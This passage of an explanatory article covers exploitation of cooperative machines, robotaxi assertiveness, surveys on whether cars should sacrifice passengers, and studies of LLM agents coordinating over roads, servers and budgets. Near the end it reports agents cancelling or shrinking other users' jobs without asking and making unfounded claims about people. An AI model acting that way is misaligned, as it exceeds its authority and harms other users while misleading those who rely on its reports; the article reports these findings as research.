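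The researchers recruited 1,152 students in China, 144 for each version of the experiment. Each student played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner every time, and each pair exchanged messages before choosing. Half of the students knew whether their partners were humans or machines. Compared with students in that half who played other humans, they cooperated this much less with each agent:

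| Agent | Difference in human cooperation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Fair | 0.11 (not statistically significant) |
| Cooperative | 0.52 |
| Selfish | 0.97 |

All three agents often agreed to cooperate. The cooperative agent always kept its promises, and the selfish one frequently broke them. The fair agent occasionally broke its promises, mostly to avoid a risk or an unequal result. Students who played against the fair agent expected other students to cooperate with it. Those who played against the cooperative agent were divided over whether people would repay its generosity or exploit it.

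The cooperative agent is the closest of the three to a planner that minimises total travel time, so its result is discouraging for collective optimisation. But the study doesn't establish why the fair agent did better. Wang and colleagues believe that people respond to a partner who cooperates but is prepared to stop. However, the relationship between broken promises and cooperation is a correlation, and the agents' messages also differed. The students played against only one language model, which is now rather old, and the comparison between Japan and the United States suggests that people elsewhere may not react in the same way.

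### From money games to the road

Players who exploited an AI in these games risked nothing, and the AI's points went to nobody, whereas a driver who cuts off an automated car risks a crash and delays its passengers. Karpus and colleagues cite evidence that people share more with a computer when they know that a human will receive the money. Drivers may therefore treat a robotaxi with a family in it better than an empty one. The car's cameras might also restrain them.

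Other differences make exploitation more likely on the road. In each of these games, people played with a stranger whose habits they could not know, whereas every car in a fleet runs much the same software. A commuter who discovers that one robotaxi always brakes knows that the others will too, and can take advantage of this every day. Cars also can't talk a driver into an agreement, as the language models did with the students.

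Some evidence comes from traffic itself. According to Wang and colleagues, drivers at junctions refuse to give way to driverless cars more often than to cars with a human driver. They cite a 2019 newspaper report that drivers and pedestrians "bullied" Uber's test cars, and a 2020 study on whether people are ready to bully automated vehicles. Karpus and colleagues cite a finding that people in China consider it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle than one with a human driver. Attitudes and press reports make the problem believable, but they don't show how often it happens or how much delay it causes.

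Highway cut-ins are also weak evidence that people exploit cooperative machines. The cars near Nashville were production models that looked ordinary, so most drivers who moved in front of them probably saw a gap and didn't realise the car was a cooperative machine.

### More assertive cars

One defence is to make self-driving cars hard to identify. In 2016, Volvo planned to leave the self-driving cars in a London trial unmarked so that other drivers would not take advantage of them. A robotaxi covered in sensors is hard to disguise, and disguising a car also keeps information from people who might want to be more careful around it.

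The alternative is to make cars refuse to give way some of the time. In the broken-down truck example, suppose the driver's payoffs are those of the Trust game: 100 points for pushing past a car that gives way, 70 if both slow down and 30 if both have to stop. If the car always gives way, a selfish driver should always push. If it refuses in a share q of cases, pushing earns an average of 100 − 70q, so slowing down is better when q is above 3/7, or about 43%. Nobody has measured these payoffs in traffic, but the example shows that a car can cooperate with drivers who slow down and still make pushing the worse choice. The car also has to be able to stop safely when a driver wrongly expects it to give way.

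Manufacturers have made their cars more assertive, though not always to stop people from exploiting them. Waymo made its robotaxis noticeably more assertive in 2025, arguing that overly passive cars disrupt traffic on busy streets. Tesla has let drivers choose how assertively its driver-assistance software behaves for years. In 2022 it recalled about 54,000 cars to remove a feature that let them roll through stop signs. In October 2025 it introduced a profile called Mad Max, with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than its "Hurry" profile, and the American road safety regulator asked the company for information.

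A robotaxi that takes its turn at a junction and doesn't let other drivers push in resembles the fair agent. A profile that changes lanes more often to save its owner time is closer to the selfish agent, which received the least cooperation. Offering such profiles also lets each owner choose how courteous their car is, and in Jiang and colleagues' simulation a mix of courtesy levels sometimes brought merging traffic almost to a standstill.

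A fleet operator has a stronger reason than a private owner to make its cars firm but fair. If a robotaxi loses ten seconds in a standoff, the other driver may behave better towards the rest of the fleet afterwards. A private owner bears the same delay, but most of the benefit goes to other people with the same kind of car.

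## Whether a car should protect its passengers or the most people

An automated car's passengers lose a few seconds when it gives way in traffic, but they could die if it also puts other people first in a crash. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in *Science* in 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked Americans whether a car should ever sacrifice its passengers and whether they would buy one that did. They call a car utilitarian if it minimises deaths, even when that means killing its passenger. A protective car saves its passengers whatever happens to other people.

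### Six surveys

The researchers surveyed 1,928 people online between June and November 2015. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each.

| Study | People | Topic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | One passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | One passenger or 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
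| 3 | 259 | The respondent and a companion, such as a relative, in the car | Most still rated the sacrifice as moral. With a relative in the car, the median likelihood of buying was 19 out of 100 for a utilitarian car and 50 for a protective one |
| 4 | 267 | 100 points to share among ways of programming a car | Killing the passenger to save ten got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for the respondent's own |
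| 5 | 376 | A law requiring the sacrifice | The median rating for morality was 70 out of 100, but average support for a law was below 50 in every version |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car under such a law | The median likelihood of buying was 21 out of 100 with the law and 59 without it |

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a scenario from Study 3 in which 20 pedestrians suddenly appear in front of a car on a bridge. The car can either kill them or plunge into the river with the respondent and a relative inside. The relative's presence affects the result. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (Kahl, 2021) reports that people who imagined riding alone still slightly preferred to buy the utilitarian car. Cars carry fewer than 1.5 people on average, so Study 3 may exaggerate a typical buyer's reluctance to buy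 one. But Study 4 found a similar reluctance without mentioning relatives.

### Why this is a social dilemma

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because each person gains by riding in a protective car, although everyone would be safer if nobody did. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a million people each own a car and also walk, and every year ten of the cars must kill either their only passenger or ten pedestrians. If all the cars are utilitarian, ten people die. If all are protective, 100 die. One person's yearly risk of dying this way is then:

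| That person's car | Everyone else's car is utilitarian | Everyone else's car is protective |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 in 100,000 | 11 in 100,000 |
| Protective | almost zero | 10 in 100,000 |

Whatever cars other people buy, a protective car lowers its owner's risk by 1 in 100,000 but raises everyone else's combined risk by ten times that amount. Buyers are therefore tempted to put themselves first, as are drivers who take turns on the two roads whenever it is their day to use road B.

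The example assumes that everyone walks as well as drives. Someone who never walks near traffic would be safest if every car were protective, and someone who doesn't own a car benefits from utilitarian cars without taking any of the risk.

### How a mandate could cost lives

Governments often solve social dilemmas by making everyone cooperate, as when they require vaccinations for schoolchildren. Bonnefon and colleagues saw two problems with requiring utilitarian cars. Most people seemed to oppose such a law, and the law could delay the adoption of autonomous vehicles, which by one estimate they cite could prevent up to 90% of crashes.

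The following figures are also invented, apart from the 90%. Suppose 10,000 people a year would die on a country's roads if humans did all the driving, and each automated car prevents 90% of the deaths that a human-driven car would cause. With 60% of cars automated, a mandate saves ten lives a year. With fewer automated cars, it saves proportionally fewer.

| | Share of cars automated | Deaths a year |
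|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 60% | 4,600 |
| Mandate, no buyers put off | 60% | 4,590 |
| Mandate, some buyers put off | 50% | about 5,490 |
| Mandate, most buyers put off | 20% | about 8,200 |

The mandate saves ten lives and each percentage point of adoption saves 90, so the mandate does more harm than good if it reduces the share of automated cars by even 0.2 points. Even if it saved 500 lives, a fall in that share from 60% to 54% would outweigh the benefit.

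But if these crashes kill so few people, the mandate hardly changes a buyer's risk. A car that prevents nine crashes in ten is much safer than one driven by a person, whoever it protects in the rare dilemma. The argument therefore depends on buyers reacting more to the idea of being sacrificed than to the actual danger. Bonnefon and colleagues expected this because such crashes provoke strong emotions, but they also warned that opinions formed in 2015 might change.

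Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, tested the argument on 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. They first asked how likely people were to buy a driverless car, on a scale from 1 to 7, without saying whom it would save in a crash. They then asked again, supposing that all driverless cars had to follow one rule:

| Rule for all driverless cars | UK average | Japan average |
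|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Save the most people | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Save the occupants | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Save the pedestrians | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Every rule made people less willing to buy an autonomous vehicle, including the rule that always protected them as passengers. This supports the worry about mandates but suggests that fear of being sacrificed is only part of the reason. Some of the drop in willingness may come from the order of the questions, since people gave their first answer before reading about whom a car might kill.

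Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that sales would be highest if buyers could choose their car's rule. About 77% of people in the UK and 79% in Japan would buy a car under at least one of the three rules, while 47% in the UK would buy if every car had to save its occupants, and 60% in Japan would buy if every car had to save pedestrians. Letting buyers choose brings back the social dilemma, but in the invented example it causes only ten extra deaths a year, far fewer than a large fall in sales would.

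### Which findings held up

In 12 of the 13 earlier studies listed by Takaguchi and colleagues, most people wanted the car to save the larger group. The largest study was the Moral Machine experiment of 2018, an online survey that collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, the strongest preferences worldwide were for saving people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young.

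These preferences vary by country. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports scores from the Moral Machine website, scaled from 0 for the country with the weakest preference for saving more people to 1 for the country with the strongest. The United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0. Japan's preference was the weakest of the 117 countries, but it could still be substantial. In Takaguchi and colleagues' survey, 55% of people in the UK wanted all cars to save the most people, while 55% in Japan wanted them to save pedestrians.

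These surveys usually force people to choose which of two groups the car should kill. A follow-up to the Moral Machine also let people choose to treat the two groups equally, and about 40% did.

People's answers also depend on whose place they imagine themselves in. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked Germans to judge crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Those who imagined being the passenger were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined being a pedestrian were the most willing. Even so, most people in the passenger role would sacrifice themselves to save several pedestrians.

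People who said they would sacrifice themselves might have said so only to look good, so Mayer and colleagues used a method that hides individual answers. It pairs a sensitive statement with a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December". Participants say only whether their answers to the two statements are the same or different. Since birth records show how many people agree with the harmless statement, researchers can work out how many agree with the sensitive one. They found no sign that people had exaggerated their willingness to sacrifice themselves.

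In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), 189 people drove a car in virtual reality. When the choice was between hitting one person and hitting two, only seven drivers hit the two. About half would drive off a cliff to save even the smallest group, and most would to save five people or more. Nobody was in real danger, though, and some participants thought the car was too slow to kill anyone.

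Studies have less consistently found a gap between what people approve of and what they would buy. It reappeared in a study of 580 people in China, who were willing to pay more for a car that saved its occupants. But 46% of Takaguchi and colleagues' UK respondents preferred to buy a car that saves the most people, while 23% wanted one that saves its occupants. When they imagined that a young relative would often ride in the car, 57% chose to save the occupants.

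Bonnefon and colleagues had mostly asked people to imagine being in the car. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) pointed out in a commentary that buyers are pedestrians too. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik later asked people to divide £50,000 between a car that would swerve, killing its passenger to save ten pedestrians, and one that would stay on course. People who imagined being the passenger gave the swerving car about £10,000 less than the other car. Those who read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians gave it £30,000 more than the other car. A second experiment had similar results.

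Martin and colleagues argue that considering both the passenger's and the pedestrian's side removes the inconsistency. But their wording also removes the temptation to buy a car that puts its passengers first, because the buyer might be the pedestrian in front of it. In real traffic, the danger to pedestrians comes from other people's cars, and buying a utilitarian car doesn't change how those cars behave. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people would support a rule for everyone than that they would buy a utilitarian car when others don't have to.

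In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025), a study from China, people generally found it more acceptable to save two pedestrians than one driver when a human made the decision, but showed no clear preference when an AI made it. They may be more willing to accept an AI that saves the driver than a driver who saves themselves.

### Rare crashes and uncertain outcomes

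Critics object that almost no real crash resembles these scenarios. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that such situations may be very rare, but argue that with millions of cars on the road, some will eventually occur. If a car has time to select whom to hit, it usually also has time to brake. Kahl quotes an engineer working on automated cars who said in 2016 that the answer is almost always "slam on the brakes", because a car can control braking more precisely than swerving and detects what is directly ahead more reliably.

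The surveys also present every outcome as certain. In a study that Kahl describes, Meder and colleagues asked 872 people about a car that could either brake in its lane, with a 20, 50 or 80% chance of killing a pedestrian, or swerve and risk killing a bystander. When both risks were 50%, people preferred the car to stay in its lane. When the risk to the bystander was unknown, they wanted an automated car to stay in its lane even if it had an 80% chance of killing the pedestrian. They were more willing to let a human driver swerve. People who say that a car should save the most lives may therefore still want it to follow a simple, predictable rule when the outcome is uncertain.

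Survey answers may also be a poor guide to sales. Nobody in these studies bought a car, and the Dutch commuters in Enschede took detours less often than people in a survey said they would. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car, and people who do buy one also compare price, comfort and overall safety, and may never ask how it would choose between two groups of people.

Some researchers have moved on to more ordinary situations. Shipman (2025) describes a North Carolina State University study of moral judgements about low-stakes traffic decisions.

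### Everyday driving also distributes risk

Even if a car never has to choose whom to kill, its speed, following distance and position in the lane affect who is likely to get hurt. Suppose a car has a cyclist on its right and a lorry on its left. In this invented example, the numbers are risks of serious injury per billion passes:

| Position in the lane | Risk to the passenger | Risk to the cyclist | Total |
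|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| In the middle | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Close to the lorry | 10 | 2 | 12 |

A car that prioritises its passenger drives close to the cyclist. A car that considers only other people drives close to the lorry, which produces the highest total risk. A car that minimises total risk drives in the middle, which triples the passenger's risk, although that risk remains tiny.

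The cyclist is in more danger because the lighter party in a collision undergoes most of the change in speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 94% of the speed at which they meet, and the car's by about 6%.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turn these choices into a calculation. Their software generates many possible paths for the next few moments and estimates each road user's risk, defined as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. It then rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other is available, and scores the rest on comfort, progress and four principles:

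- keep the average risk low
- keep differences in risk between people small
- reduce the worst harm that anyone could suffer
- give somewhat less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.

The last principle could also discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop.

In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the researchers compared this planner with one that considered only its own car's risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, risks to the car were similar under both planners, but risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were considerably lower under the ethical planner. The benefit to pedestrians and cyclists was much less clear in the few simulated crashes. The test left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

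Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that people in the same situation can face different risks. For example, a driver may not know that an automated car is about to emerge from their blind spot, even if the automated car has clearly detected them. In 683 simulated scenarios, a car that gave equal weight to its own risk and other people's took on 7.5 to 8.7% more risk than one that considered only its own, and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. A car that considered only other people's risk did worst overall because it put itself in too much danger.

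The percentages are uncertain because the researchers had to assume how well other drivers could predict the car's movements, and the other vehicles didn't react to it. But these results concern decisions that a car makes on every trip, and a small increase in a small risk is much easier for passengers to accept than the certain death described in the crash surveys. Passengers would probably never notice the increase, which makes it easier to impose but also lets a manufacturer shift risk onto cyclists unnoticed.

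### What the rules require

Germany's transport ministry set up a commission of 14 experts, including executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, to write ethical rules for automated driving. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Under these rules, automated cars should drive defensively so that dilemmas don't arise, and the state should license them only if they cause less harm than human drivers. In an unavoidable crash, human life comes before animals and property, and a car must not choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition.

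The rules on numbers are harder to interpret. They prohibit offsetting victims against one another, but under them "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". They also prohibit people who create traffic risks from sacrificing those who are not involved. This seems to rule out a car that protects only its passengers, but it doesn't clearly require a car to kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians. Mayer and colleagues read the rules as neither requiring nor forbidding the sacrifice of a few people to save many. If the choice is between ten passengers and one uninvolved pedestrian, the rules protect the pedestrian, whereas most of Mayer and colleagues' respondents would have saved the passengers.

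The part about general programming appears to conflict with a ruling by Germany's constitutional court that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save a larger number of people on the ground. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the commission answers that the people on the plane are identifiable, while a car's programmers don't know who its victims will be. In the example with a million car owners, a utilitarian rule lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will crash. That is less reassuring to someone who rarely walks. Also, by the time of the crash, the car's sensors have detected particular people.

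A government could try to avoid the adoption problem by forcing everyone to use automated cars, but the commission considers this ethically questionable. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made part of the commission's advice binding. Under the law, when a car can't avoid endangering human life, its software must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

Later European guidance concentrates on everyday risk. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended in 2020 that carmakers treat crash dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management and give pedestrians and cyclists about as much protection as other road users. Under a United Nations framework, automated vehicles must not cause "any non-tolerable risk", which leaves open how much risk is tolerable. Geisslinger and colleagues' software needs a number for tolerable risk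 and a weight for each principle. They used equal weights in their tests and left the real values to public debate.

Manufacturers have reason to avoid the subject. In 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told the magazine Car and Driver that the company's automated cars would save the people inside. After public criticism, Mercedes-Benz's parent company, Daimler, said the magazine had misquoted him and that neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh human lives.

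## Personal AI agents that share a limited resource

A carmaker can program all its cars to share risk the same way, but a personal AI agent works for one person. These agents are programs, mostly built on large language models, that book appointments, place orders or run computer jobs for their user. They increasingly compete with other people's agents for the same appointment slots or computing time.

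Suppose each of the 600 drivers on the two roads had a loyal agent that looked only for that driver's fastest trip. If all the agents chose well, they would produce the user equilibrium, with trips of 23.3 minutes. A coordinator, a single agent acting for everyone, could lower the average to the optimum of 22.5 minutes, a saving of 50 seconds per trip. But if all the loyal agents made the same prediction and picked the same road, every trip would take 30 minutes, seven and a half minutes longer than the optimum.

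Groups of personal agents can do badly for three reasons. Their users may have conflicting goals, so one can gain only if another loses. The agents may fail to coordinate, for example because they don't pass on information or because each leaves a decision to the others. Agents built on the same model may also reason so similarly that they all make the same choice when they would do better to spread out. Only conflicting goals set individual interests against collective ones. The other two problems can leave every user worse off than necessary, and solving them need not harm anyone.

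### A warning that filled one road

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, simulated a commute in which 50 AI agents chose between two identical roads every morning. If n of the N drivers take a road, the trip takes

20 + 80n/N minutes

A nearly empty road therefore takes about 20 minutes, an evenly shared road takes 60, and a road that everybody uses takes 100. Each agent was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI language model. It received the rules, the road it took and its travel time on each of the last five days, and a traffic message sent to every agent. It was also instructed to think about how other drivers might react to the same information. The agents could not communicate with each other.

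The researchers tested four versions of the message, each in ten runs of 60 days:

| Daily message | Average minutes | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Almost all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | About 70% took the road that had been faster |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | Split almost evenly |
| The tip, with a warning that many others may follow it | 95 | About 96% used the same road |

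An even split would take 60 minutes, and agents choosing by coin toss would average 60.8, so only the plain tip came close. With the warning, almost no agents took the recommended road. Because it stayed empty, the next day's message recommended it again with the same warning, and the agents avoided it again. None of the ten groups had escaped this pattern in runs extended to 100 days.

With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. This is not a user equilibrium, because any agent on the crowded road could have arrived in 26.4 minutes by being the only one to switch. Individual and collective interests don't conflict here either. The even split is the system optimum, and it is also the equilibrium, because a driver who left it would need 61.6 minutes instead of 60. An agent that moved from the crowded road to the other road would have served its own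 user better and also shortened the average trip.

The agents didn't correct this mistake with experience. In groups of 20, the few that tried the empty road typically went back to the crowded one the next day, even though the trip had taken less than an hour. Each agent gave a one-sentence reason for its choice, and in the run that the researchers analysed, 89% of the reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. A model's explanation may not reflect what produced its choice, but these fit the behaviour. Most agents seem to have stayed on the crowded road because they expected the others to leave it.

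### Why it helped to warn only some of them

The result improved when only a minority received the warning. In groups of 20 agents, the researchers gave it to some and yesterday's travel times to the rest:

| Agents warned, out of 20 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes | 71 | 65 | 69 | 80 | 95 |

Agents that see travel times tend to overreact, and about 70% take the road that was faster yesterday. Only about 4% of warned agents take it. If 30 agents in a group of 100 receive the warning, the two biases cancel out, because about 49 of the other 70 and one of the 30 would choose that road, for a total of 50. The actual groups were less balanced than this because the numbers on each road still varied from day to day.

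More information also had mixed effects. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning cut the average from 95 minutes to 86, but adding them to the plain tip raised it from 64 to 80. A message that sounds more helpful can make traffic worse, so anyone who sends traffic messages to AI agents has to test how a whole group responds.

The effect also depends on the model. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, only about a quarter of agents followed the plain tip, and the warning cut this to 13%. The warning added only three to five minutes to the average trip, and neither model's agents settled on one road as GPT-5.4 mini's had.

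Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering cut the average trip with the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model that reasons by default, got stuck on one road even with the plain tip, and its trips averaged 92 minutes. More reasoning therefore does not reliably solve the problem, since an agent can use it to second-guess the others. The instruction to think about other drivers' reactions may have encouraged this in all the models.

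### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also paid 240 people to play the game in groups of 20, with a bonus for short trips. Their trips averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw yesterday's travel times and 61.8 minutes when they saw the tip and warning. Choosing by coin toss would also have averaged 62.0 minutes. GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

The people probably did better because differences in how they responded to the tip kept the roads balanced, though the experiment doesn't prove this. Some nearly always followed the tip, some nearly always avoided it, and most kept the same tendency throughout the session. Together they took the recommended road about half the time. Under the warning, 98 of 100 GPT agents followed the tip on fewer than one day in ten, compared with 11 of 120 people.

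Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some of the players were AI agents, but not how many:

| Agents / people | Average minutes, everyone | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 15 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 / 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 / 5 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and the people learned to take it. In the groups with 15 agents, people followed the recommendation 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% of the time in the last ten. They don't seem to have worked out how many agents they were playing with. On average, they guessed that about two thirds of the group were agents, whether the true share was a quarter or three quarters.

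With 15 agents on one road, the five people do best by all taking the other. The agents' trips then take 80 minutes and the people's take 40. The people came close to this result. It resembles the way people exploit cooperative machines in two-person games, but here they did not gain at the agents' expense, because each person who left the crowded road made it faster for everyone still on it. An agent that followed them would have needed only 44 minutes instead of 80.

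*Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) finds a similar threshold in theory. On two routes, players who follow the crowd don't reduce efficiency as long as they are a minority, because the other players can balance them. The GPT agents moved together without copying anyone, and the average hardly rose until they outnumbered the people.

With 15 agents, the average trip across the whole group took 71 minutes, compared with 96 minutes in all-agent groups, but nobody's own trip was close to 71 minutes. If the agents had belonged to real commuters, the people who delegated their choice would have spent almost twice as long on the road as those who chose for themselves. This result counts against using a personal agent, although the agent's loyalty was not the cause.

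### Similar agents and different numbers

The same weakness appears outside traffic. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter or a city. When rewarded for giving the same answer as a partner, two copies of a model matched 72% of the time and two people matched 31% of the time. When rewarded for giving different answers, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

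The models often recognised in their written reasoning that they needed an obscure answer, but two copies can reason their way to the same one. Pairing different models helped, as did making their answers more random, though both changes also made it harder for the models to match when matching was the aim. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari tested a remedy. Each agent had one job to run on either of two servers. Server A had broken down and recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable. In the main test, nine agents had one chance left before the deadline. Server A could take six jobs and server B could take two. All nine agents received a record showing that A was working again.

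The best result is eight completed jobs, for example with seven agents trying A and two trying B. No agent could then improve its chances by switching, so individual and collective interests again do not conflict. But nearly every agent built on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5 tried A. Those groups completed about six jobs and left B idle, although an agent had only a two-in-three chance on A and would have been certain to succeed on B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents instead favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs.

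All nine agents had received exactly the same text, so each was equally likely to choose A. If agents decide independently with the same odds, the best they can average is 7.4 jobs, by choosing A about 74% of the time. The researchers tried to do better than six by adding a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's text, without explaining what it was for:

| Jobs completed, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number for all nine | A different number for each |
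|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Across all the groups, the agents received the same set of numbers in both versions, and Sol sent almost the same share of requests to A. The improvement came from varying the numbers within each group. Sol seems to have used its number as a threshold. In a related test, it never chose B when the number was below 0.7 and chose B two thirds of the time when the number was higher. So if everyone in a group has the same high number, most of them choose B, which can take only two jobs.

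Giving the agents different numbers didn't help Haiku until the researchers told them how to use the numbers. When agents with a number below 0.22 had to use B and the rest had to use A, Haiku and Sol each completed 7.46 jobs. A vaguer rule, which sent agents with low numbers to B and let the others choose, reduced Luna's result from 6.25 to 5.25 because too many of the others also chose B. Telling agents how many others were competing didn't solve the problem either.

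Crowding onto one server matters only when capacity is short. The agents lost nothing by all choosing A when six jobs were left instead of nine, or when there was one more round before the deadline. Real systems often have such slack, so agents that make decisions the same way may cause no trouble until a resource runs out.

Giving each agent a number can't settle a real conflict between its user's interest and the system optimum. On roads A and B, assignment by number could send 200 of the 600 agents to B, and no agent would have a reason to disobey. The system optimum needs 300 agents on B, but each of them could then save its user five minutes by taking A, so a loyal agent that understood this would ignore its number.

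Even the format of the information agents receive can change how they behave together. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), Ezaki and his colleagues had agents move around a circle after reading where the others were. GPT agents synchronized when they read a numerical summary but not when they read a histogram. Claude agents did the opposite, at least when agents influenced one another more strongly. A designer who wants agents to spread out can't assume that a format that works for one model will work for another.

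### One coordinator or one agent for each user

Agents that can talk to one another might be expected to sort these problems out. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a coordinator that served them all. They used four settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running AI jobs. In one scenario, the jobs need almost three times the budget.
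- Four programmers want their code changes merged before a release, and there isn't time to test them all.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so routine patients have to move.
- A group places a shared food order or booking, and one member has a particular request, such as eating early because of medication.

In the first two settings, the score is the value of the work completed as a share of the best possible result. In the clinic, it is the share of cases in which the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the displaced patient gets a new one. These are the results for two of Anthropic's models when team members could send messages:

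| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because in the teams the person who made the request had their own agent to defend it.

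The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of loyalty, since a coordinator also sees every request and can act on all of them. The teams' failures suggest that information and responsibility mattered more than loyalty. As the teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Nobody had the job of deciding which work was most important. The programmers' agents likewise merged changes in an order that had little to do with the value of the changes.

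Agents also acted before reading their messages. In the group orders, another agent had almost always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but the message was in that agent's context in only 47 to 67% of cases. Most teams made at least one edit that went against the request, and more than half of the Claude teams made an unfounded claim about somebody. Opus 5, one of the two models under test, identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its judgements against those of humans.

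Communication didn't always help. Without messages, the teams sharing the computing budget achieved only 7% and 2% of the best result. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81%) than with them (70%). When Opus 5 teams failed to book an urgent patient with scattered information in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts in 80% of cases. The agents tended to offer a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

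Simple instructions fixed much of this. In the clinic, the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from others, such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above their coordinators' rates. Teams merging code reached 97% with both models once they knew the release manager's priorities and dropped the least important change, which also beat the coordinators' rates.

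For the computing budget, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not. In the group orders, a team lead didn't help, but a check that blocked the order until the agent placing it had read its messages did. When the researchers reran failed orders with Opus 5, the agents honoured the request 73% of the time with the check and 46% without it.

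These results show that giving everyone their own agent need not ruin the collective result. They don't show that teams with good instructions are better than coordinators, because the coordinators apparently worked without the same help and might have improved too. Each remedy also suited one setting, and somebody with authority over the whole system had to impose it, whereas nobody has that authority when people's agents happen to meet on a booking site.

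### When the users really do disagree

Coordination can't prevent all of the loss in these settings. If the budget covers a third of the jobs, some jobs won't get done. Paliskara and colleagues found that agents built on GPT models and on Qwen, a Chinese model, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved a higher total than runs of the same scenario without it. A researcher whose job was cancelled overnight by a stranger's agent has the same complaint as a driver on road B, except that nobody told the researcher about it.

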